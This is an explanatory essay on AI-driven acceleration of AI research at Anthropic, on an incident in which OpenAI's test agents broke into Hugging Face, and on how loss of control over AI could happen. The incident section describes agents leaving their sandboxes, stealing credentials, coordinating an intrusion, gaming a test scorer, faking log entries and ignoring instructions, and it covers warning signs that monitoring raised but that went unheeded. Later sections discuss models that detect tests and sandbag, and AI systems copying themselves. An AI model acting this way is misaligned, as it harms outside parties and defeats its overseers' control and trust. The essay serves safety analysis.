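METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic showed them test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staff numbers, records of code, and what the company spent on running AI agents, according to METR's list, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, though the most sensitive topics were off limits.

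In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they relied on missing material.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", and he accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. His reason is fair, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. METR says its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to fit the redacted evidence together.

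METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public for the first time, so it had a motive to look both fast and safe.

### Twice the old rate

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many AI tests into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

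Press reports also give a wider range of 1.3 to 3. This is METR's judgement of how much faster the models are really improving at well-specified tasks, allowing for the possibility that the index is misleading. The confidence interval reflects only the uncertainty in estimating the change in the index from test scores.

The index could overstate or understate the acceleration. It favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other tasks. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison. If the company's normal rate was a quarter higher than the measured baseline, an acceleration of 1.9 would fall to about 1.5. However, METR notes that some growth rates have risen further recently, and that the index has sometimes understated how much more useful a new model is in practice.

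Much of the evidence for acceleration comes from models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic's technical report on a public model, Haiku 5.5, had put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the public models alone would also be consistent with progress jumping once, with the model Mythos, and otherwise keeping to its old pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that explanation.

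### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that computing power did not cause the change. Anthropic's use of it was already growing every year before October 2025, and the growth did not speed up.

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers the number very uncertain. The 80 per cent is a share of the increase in speed, not of the research itself. Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its old rate, so the increase is 0.9, and 80 per cent of that is about 0.7. If the contributions simply add up, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI, and AI makes its progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

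Other causes probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. Rodriguez suggests in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but that none of these explains why it has lasted. Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning on this point, so readers can't judge how firmly METR ruled out these causes.

Anthropic's employees gave far higher figures. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

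In May, METR (2026) had already found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, but they had taken 19 per cent longer. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but people's ability to judge their own productivity probably has not.

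The company as a whole was progressing only about twice as fast. Even if the 12-fold figure for individuals were right, most of that gain would be lost before it reached the finished model, for instance while people wait for chips to run their experiments.

Counting code is one way to estimate productivity without relying on people's opinions. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, still argues that the increase implies coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's total output. He assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and he notes that others at METR disagree with him.

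The estimated gain in research output depends heavily on how much each doubling of code is assumed to add. Eight times as much code is three doublings, which would double research output if each raised it by 26 per cent, but increase it by only a third if each raised it by 10 per cent. Researchers who can produce code with little effort will also write more of it for small purposes, such as a chart they would once have done without, which lowers the true gain.

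### Why a doubled rate does not show a runaway

A loop gain well below 1 could produce the whole acceleration. Suppose people supply one unit of progress every round, and each unit improves the tools enough to add half a unit in the next round. Progress rises from 1 unit a round and levels off near 2. The table compares this with a loop that gets very little outside input but has a gain of 1.1.

| Round | Progress per round: gain 0.5, 1 unit added each round | Progress per round: gain 1.1, 0.1 added each round |
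|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 2.0 | 5.3 |

At round 4 both loops run at 1.9 times their original speed, so a reader couldn't tell them apart from that number alone. The shape of the curve would help, since the left-hand loop makes its biggest jump at the start and the right-hand loop gains more each round. The recent rises in some of Anthropic's growth rates look more like the right-hand column, but an estimate that could be anything from 1.5 to 2.8 is much too coarse to reveal the shape.

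The absence of obstacles doesn't settle the question either, since neither loop in the table runs into one and the left-hand loop still levels off. METR saw no evidence of limits on data, chips or new methods that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of these limits changed several times during the assessment and it isn't confident in the result.

Cunningham and colleagues' condition concerns what happens when staff and computing power stay fixed. In July they judged that the feedback was still too weak to meet it. METR's November finding is consistent with that judgment, because Anthropic's computing power kept growing throughout the year.

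To test the condition, a company would have to measure how long its software takes to double in efficiency with a constant number of people and chips. The condition holds if each doubling takes less time than the one before. No company in a race will stop buying chips for an experiment, but it could run a small one by giving two similar teams the same chips and research problems, with the newest model for one team and the previous model for the other. The difference in their progress would show how much the last improvement speeds up the next. Repeating this with each new model would show whether the models' help was growing faster than the problems were getting harder.

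METR came closer to such data than any previous outsider because it saw Anthropic's records of how efficient the company's training methods had become. But the public version of the assessment relies mostly on the index, which rises with computing power as well as with better software.

In a wider loop, AI also earns money that pays for more chips. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026 up to the time he wrote. The total grew faster as Anthropic became a bigger part of it, even if neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sped up, because Anthropic had been growing by about ten times a year and OpenAI, he points out, by only three to four. Research could show the same effect if work shifted towards the areas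 where AI helps most.

### The laboratories' own measures

Anthropic has set itself a threshold based on the speed of progress rather than on loop gain. The company has said that by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one, it should have taken specific steps to monitor activity within its AI development and to make its models harder to steal.

In its public risk report of August, Anthropic described AI's help as substantial but put the speed-up below twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report was less definite. The private version's central estimate was just under twofold. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private report that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

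KSL quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning line.

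Anthropic's estimates kept changing through the autumn. In September, its technical report on the model Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and it gave 1.7 for Haiku 5.5. Given the uncertainty, these figures differ little from METR's 1.9. A threshold of exactly 2 works badly with measurements this uncertain, because a company can stay below it for months by choosing one defensible estimate over another.

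Anthropic also reported in September that, according to ratings by its own models, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. If the 26 per cent were a share of working time, and Claude finished all of it instantly while people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Most of the acceleration would therefore have to come from AI helping people with the work they still lead. Anthropic's staff likewise told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant, though with signs that it will soon contribute more on its own.

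On 6 September OpenAI announced in its post *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the system completed successfully still needed a person to step in. OpenAI hopes to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express quotes the company as "making strong progress" towards one.

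The writer Ramez Naam is less impressed. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, also from September, he interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. The intern might do more of the routine work every month without getting better at research, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't include a measure of how much faster the company improves its models as a result.

### Interviews with AI researchers

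In August and September 2025, just before Anthropic's acceleration began, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about what they thought would happen when AI automated their work (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). They had invited 182 people, and each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at a leading AI company, nine were at universities, and the rest came from other companies and non-profit organisations.

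Twenty of the 25 people named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then gradually takes over research. They disagreed about what would come next. People at the leading companies found explosive growth more plausible than academics did.

These counts show what a particular group thought and are not a poll of the field. Six out of seven people invited did not take part. Some participants came from a search for papers on "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and ten came through personal contacts or recommendations. People who have written about an idea, or whose friends think about it, are more likely to take it seriously. That applies to critics too, and the study did look for some.

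One of their predictions has held up well. According to the study's summary, 17 participants expected companies to increasingly keep their best research systems to themselves. In a more detailed breakdown, only half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected this, while a fifth expected public release and the rest thought it would vary. The most common reason for secrecy was that a company would not want to speed up its competitors. Anthropic later gave almost word for word the same reason for its redactions. Participants also mentioned that chips used to serve customers can't be used for research. The need to earn money and satisfy investors came up in ten interviews as a reason for public release.

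A professor told the interviewers that people would become the bottleneck in AI research, and that companies would then "try to remove the humans, by all means". If they succeeded, the slow steps in the research might not last long. People still direct the research at Anthropic.

### How forecasters took the news

Some forecasters had expected much less. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. METR's entire confidence interval is above that range, although METR's looser range just touches it. Rodriguez says METR's findings changed the minds of some experts who had thought recursive self-improvement was further off.

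Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, compared the findings with Anthropic's safety policy and concluded that the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Peter Wildeford, another forecaster, wrote that outsiders can see little because companies have stronger models than they sell and run them with roughly 10,000 times the computing power an ordinary customer can use. The public would therefore notice an acceleration late, even if nobody was trying to hide it.

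Mowshowitz changed his forecast only a little because he had already expected something like this. He puts progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, and writes that a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year until full recursive self-improvement. He also acknowledges that the estimates may be wrong, progress may hit a bottleneck, or people may stop the companies.

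Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's figures on how much research Claude leads, and projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. He finds it reassuring that other methods give similar dates, but several of them extend the same recent trend. Claude's share rose from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months, probably fastest where the work was easiest to hand over. The remaining work includes choosing which problems to pursue, and McCandlish, describing METR's findings, wrote that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

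Todd's dates are for automation, and even if they are right, the loop gain could still be below 1 by then. It could also pass 1 sooner, while people still lead much of the work.

McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands relative to its safety policy. The analysis would be more useful if it estimated how much of the past year's progress Anthropic could have made with the chips and staff it had in October 2025. Another estimate of the overall speed would add little to METR's.

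## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a copy of an AI model that carries out a task on its own by running commands on a computer. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

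Two long accounts came out on 26 August. One was a technical report by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), was by two members of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. It describes what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, and could remove non-public information from their account. Their remit did not include judging OpenAI's response, so OpenAI itself is the main source on that subject.

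### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests to measure the most its models could do. Each agent had its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment meant to keep it away from the internet and other agents.

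Many of the tasks probably have no solution. OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model, and the test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into through the given flaw. An agent that gave up on such a task would have done no harm, but OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the attack to be persistent, and it rarely gave up. This unreleased model ran about 95 per cent of the agents involved, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest. Of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other, 93 per cent were among the unsolved 198.

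OpenAI also found that training had encouraged the agents to bypass restrictions. Some training tasks were broken too, and agents that got round the restrictions sometimes earned a reward, which made the model more likely to do it again. In one of the training runs that produced the research model, this kind of probing became more frequent as the run went on.

### 1,200 agents and a message board

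Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. The next day, some of them discovered they could leave each other messages in a shared system that supplied them with software. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and others adopted rules for pausing or vetoing risky steps. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that the rest could learn about how the test worked.

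Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have passed without attacking Hugging Face.

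In a later analysis quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face instead called the whole intrusion an attempt to "steal the test solutions". OpenAI's report also says that the agents were looking for solutions. Interest in the scorer and interest in solutions overlapped a good deal. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent of them, and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. These figures are rough because AI agents classified the motives and the investigators had no time to check the results carefully.

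The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Yet when one agent asked the others whether it could email a real researcher for access to some data, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a person, and the first dropped it.

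Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contain small faked entries. The investigators found that the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer and hardly ever thought about deceiving people. But the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read so much material, and because the same model had powered some of the attacking agents, they could not rule out that it had misled them.

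### What the agents reached

According to OpenAI, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's working machines, copied four private collections of its code, and took credentials for its internal network and messaging system. They also misused an account at another company, which OpenAI does not name, and a machine someone was renting from the cloud provider Modal.

The known harm was small compared with the access the agents had gained. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with public models and datasets. The only customer data the agents reached was five datasets of solutions to ExploitGym and a similar test, according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying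 to break things". One agent decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because it saw large ethical risks, though it kept using the stolen credentials. Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials, hire outside investigators and report the break-in to the police.

### How late the brakes worked

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

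| Date in 2026 | What could have stopped the agents | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Both continue in June |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert | Staff trace it to ExploitGym and let the test run on |
| 5 July | After a crash, staff find that agents have taken over an internal system | Staff rebuild it and tests resume on 7 July; agents are back on the internet on 8 July |
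| 12 July | Many of the attacking agents stop at the same moment | The attack slows sharply |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts the intruders out | The attack on Hugging Face ends |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool raises another alert | OpenAI starts shutting the test down five and a half hours later |
| 25 July | OpenAI halts all training and use of the research model | OpenAI has locked the model away |

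Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the early entries as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Two weeks before the attack, on 27 June, staff received an alert and correctly identified the test that had triggered it. They also saw that agents were using a message board, but the people in charge of incident response had still not grasped its significance in early July.

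All eleven of the agents that had done most to coordinate the attack had stopped by early morning on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they suspect that some outside process ended the runs, since so many stopped together. This may have done more to curb the attack than any deliberate attempt to stop it, because much less activity remained by the time Hugging Face locked out the other agents.

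Hugging Face detected the attack with AI tools that sort through security records. Its investigators then had to analyze about 17,600 actions, including many failed attempts that made the successful ones harder to find. They first tried leading commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. OpenAI had switched off such filters for the agents that carried out the attack. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, and finished the analysis in hours. It says this work would usually take days.

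The alert of 19 July was about agents that were now breaking into OpenAI's own systems, and at first nobody connected this with Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. It had already cancelled two after the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail of the story, because it was how OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible.

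OpenAI estimates, with hindsight, that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The new rules for responding to alerts may matter more, since an alert is useful only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. In July agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to administrator access on several groups of machines in under 13 hours, so a pause after one hour would have come early in that period.

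### Pauses in training, and the Medicare case

OpenAI shut down the research model in several steps. By 23 July, it believed it had shut down everything running on that family of models, but it later found another version and shut that down on 29 July.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused, for two weeks, a type of training that prepares its latest models for release. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then ended that run and paused other training and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

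Pausing agents limits what they can do next, but the people they have already affected still need to be told. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the first break-in. A portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was accessed on 18 June, and OpenAI notified the Australian government 84 days later, on 10 September. Hugging Face had caught the intruders itself and could shut them out without waiting for OpenAI, but an organisation that hasn't noticed a break-in won't know to replace its passwords until somebody tells it.

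Anthropic, Meta and Google have made similar disclosures. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

### How much of it was a runaway?

The July attack partly fits the picture of a technology rolling over a crest. OpenAI gave the initial push by training the models, setting the tasks, and supplying the computing power.

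On 11 July, after one agent had shown a way into Hugging Face, the share of agents on the message board that took part rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent. If the number of agents on the board had stayed the same, about three and a half would have joined for each one already involved. Discoveries attracted agents, who made further discoveries, so the loop gain was probably above 1 for some hours.

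This growth depended on agents that OpenAI had launched, and it slowed when few were left to join, much as the 1988 worm would have run out of computers. Most of the activity stopped when the runs ended on 12 July. But a week later, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's systems.

The agents developed better tools and better ways of working together, but they did not retrain the models they ran on, so no AI system improved itself. OpenAI's training, which people ran, had rewarded some of the same behaviour.

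The claim that nobody can stop the process fits this case worst, because OpenAI could switch off the test and did so within hours of deciding to. But it had lost control of the agents for a time, because they were ignoring an explicit instruction to use only the given flaw and OpenAI didn't know what they were doing. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data.

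## What losing control of AI would mean in practice

Whether OpenAI lost control of its agents in July 2026 depends on the definition. The people who write rules for AI define loss of control differently, mainly in how long it must last and how much harm it must do.

### Three definitions

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the broadest definition. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) quotes it as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". By this definition, OpenAI lost control of its agents in July. It could still shut them down, but it couldn't direct them reliably, because they ignored an explicit instruction.

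The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control more strictly. The report reviews research and has the support of more than 30 countries, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*. The 2025 edition reserved the term for AI systems that "come to operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". OpenAI had a clear path to regaining control because it could end the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also distinguishes active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines people's control, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their control weakens.

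California's law SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. Loss of control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody has reported an injury from the July attack, so it would not count.

These differences make sense because the documents have different purposes. Companies following the EU code look for dangers in advance, so a broad definition means some extra testing for them. California collects reports of things that have already gone wrong, and a broad definition would overwhelm its officials with reports of small faults. A US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would include any AI system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". OpenAI's agent Operator did that when a user asked it only to find the cheapest option and it bought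 something.

The EU code also applies to few companies. The people who drafted its safety chapter say in a statement on a Future of Life Institute website that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have such duties under the EU's AI Act. The code is voluntary, though it helps companies comply with the Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

### From a wrong purchase to extinction

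Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research put possible losses of control on a scale. They read 130 works on advanced AI and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control. Only 12 were detailed enough for them to estimate the economic damage.

They call the mildest degree a "deviation", which causes some harm but is easy to contain. Operator's purchase is one example. Another is a coding agent that deleted an entire database after being told to change nothing. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, but people eventually contain it. A "strict" loss is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

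A deviation becomes a bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage. That figure is a 2011 US government threshold for treating a cyberattack on data as a national event, adjusted for inflation. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded, four were strict, and none was a deviation. Stix and colleagues therefore don't count deviations as loss of control, although the EU's wording could cover them.

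However, money is a poor measure of control. Stix and colleagues wanted to score each scenario for how severe the harm is and how hard it is to stop, but they used the same dollar figure for both. If an AI system copied itself onto thousands of neglected computers and only used a little electricity there, nobody could be sure of shutting it down, yet the damage would be small enough to class it as a deviation. A more useful measure is what people can still do, as in this table.

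| Can people still... | Deviation | Bounded loss | Permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| see what the system does? | Yes, though perhaps only afterwards | Only partly | Perhaps, but they can't act on it |
| correct it? | Yes, by changing its instructions, access or training | Not while it is running | No |
| shut it down? | Yes, at little cost | Only by also shutting down things they need | No |
| do without it? | Yes | Yes, with hardship | No, or nobody is left to try |

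The July attack belongs in the first column. OpenAI discovered its agents' role a week after the attack ended, and could then shut them down.

A scenario from the research organisation RAND, which Stix and colleagues use as an example, belongs in the second. An AI system locks administrators out of the computers that run critical services, and work at hospitals and ports nearly stops. People eventually take the computers offline, but the system resists removal, and recovery is slow.

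Losing one of these abilities can make people lose the others too. A company that can't see what a system is doing doesn't know what to correct, and a hospital that can't do without a system won't shut it down, even if the off switch works. People who fear a sudden loss of control mostly expect it to start with systems that hide what they do, at the top of the table, while a gradual loss would start with systems that people can no longer do without, at the bottom.

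### The sudden route

In the sudden route, an AI system with an aim of its own gains resources faster than people respond. A system has an aim if it keeps steering towards some result, whether or not it is conscious.

Loss of control can start when training gives an AI system an aim that nobody intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to that spot, which during training looked the same as learning to collect the coin. Someone could also deliberately give a system a harmful aim.

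The system must then pass its safety tests. Some models can already detect when they are being tested. During one evaluation, OpenAI's o3 wrote that the task might be a test, then wrote a question about whether to do badly on purpose "to get deployed". In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on ability tests when researchers told them a high score would lead to restrictions.

Next, because the system is useful, the company gives it more access. This is especially risky in AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) warns that a system with an unwanted aim could "poison" the development of its successors. As people do less of the research, they may also lose the expertise to notice this.

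Finally, the system gets hold of passwords, money or computing power that its supervisors don't know about, and copies itself to machines the company doesn't own, so switching off the original no longer stops it. Suppose every copy makes one more copy each day, and defenders then delete half of all the copies. The total stays the same, so the loop gain is 1. If they delete 40 per cent a day, the gain is 1.2 and the number of copies doubles in about four days. If they delete 60 per cent, the gain is 0.8 and the copies die out, though clearing 1,000 of them takes about a month.

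Defenders can use AI too, which may be enough when both sides work entirely on computers. Chan and colleagues are more worried about physical threats. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. But a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each person.

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI systems still lacked several abilities that a loss of control would require. Agents failed at longer tasks and lost track of their progress. In one laboratory study, a model copied what researchers presented as its own code and weights to a new server. However, models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power.

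Some of this looked out of date five months later, when OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials and kept up their attack for more than two days. The agents did much of what a sudden loss of control would require. But they ran on OpenAI's computing power, and there is no report that they copied themselves elsewhere, which would have made a loss of control hard to reverse.

This route also works only if every step succeeds. A system with an unwanted aim can't spread if it has no way to reach other computers, and a system able to break into any computer may never have a reason to do so. An intelligence explosion would make the route more dangerous, because systems would gain new abilities before people had learned to supervise the old ones. But a sudden loss of control doesn't require an intelligence explosion, since a single capable system might be enough.

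### The gradual route

The second route does not require any AI system to disobey anyone. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national output goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. If AI can do the work, institutions lose much of their reason to look after people.

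Losing control of AI might start with a company that replaces staff with AI because its competitors have. Companies that refuse lose business. Young people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves fewer skilled people and gives employers another reason to use AI. This positive feedback can begin before AI is able to do those jobs.

People who earn less also have less influence as customers. The government collects more of its taxes from AI profits and less from wages. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries that rely on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on their citizens and can ignore them. If the government also automates its offices and police, it no longer employs people who might refuse an unjust order. And if people get most of their news and advice from AI, they may find it harder to organise against any of this.

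People could end up rich but with little influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Butler imagined much the same when he wrote that machines would keep people the way people keep horses. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

Fixing one part of the problem can make another part worse. Suppose the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can then buy what they need, but they rely on income from a government that doesn't depend on them.

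There is some evidence that people come to rely on AI in this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which clinicians who had used AI for several months became about 6 per cent worse at detecting tumours without it. In an experiment, 2,784 participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. These small effects on individuals are far from showing that a whole society could lose its influence.

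*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment also assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped when AI could do half of all jobs, governments and companies would still need people for the other half.

The comparison with oil states is not conclusive either. Norway is rich in oil and democratic, perhaps because it was already a democracy when it found the oil. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway still needs its people as workers, officials and soldiers. Nobody has yet seen a democracy that doesn't need its citizens in any of these roles, so we can't tell whether voting alone would protect them.

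If people lost control of AI gradually, they would have plenty of time to act but no obvious moment to do so. Each step might look like a sensible purchase, and a company or country that held back alone would fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want to track people's influence directly, for example by measuring the share of major company decisions that AI makes. They admit that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

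### The case that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think utopian and catastrophic forecasts both wrongly treat AI as a separate species. They compare AI to electricity and say that calling AI normal "is not to understate its impact" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

*AI as Normal Technology* argues that control comes from many ordinary measures, so people don't need to work out how to give a superintelligent machine the right aims. Velikov's summary in the paper lists audits, monitoring, fail-safes, circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges, "least privilege" (giving a program only the access it needs for its task), and mathematical proofs that a program behaves as intended.

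Layered safeguards can be very strong if they fail independently. If a dangerous action has to get past five safeguards and each fails one time in ten, all five fail together once in 100,000 attempts. But an AI system that knows how the safeguards work may get past all of them in the same attempt, and a company in a hurry may neglect all of them at once.

The July attack offers evidence for both sides. OpenAI's several layers of safeguards failed to contain its agents, but Hugging Face's ordinary security measures detected them and shut them out.

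Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to adopt AI slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. They looked at about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old methods. When hospitals tried a newer tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, it missed two thirds of cases. If people keep AI away from important decisions until it has proved reliable, neither route leads to much loss of control.

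*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, argues that the boldest users, not the most cautious, determine how fast AI spreads. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to approve it. Its argument is strongest for AI companies, which face little regulation, know the technology best and use their newest models immediately.

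Their views on the gradual route may be closer than they appear from the argument. In an interview discussed in *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, Narayanan describes a future in which company heads leave most or all big decisions to AI. He sees this as compatible with AI being a normal technology, but Kulveit and colleagues would count it as a loss of human influence.

The writer Derek Thompson reports another of their arguments, that new technologies normally go through an early period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up, as coal mining did. That fairly describes many industries, but people could regulate mines after a disaster because the disaster ended, so the precedent applies better to deviations and bounded losses than to permanent losses.

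### What extinction forecasts rest on

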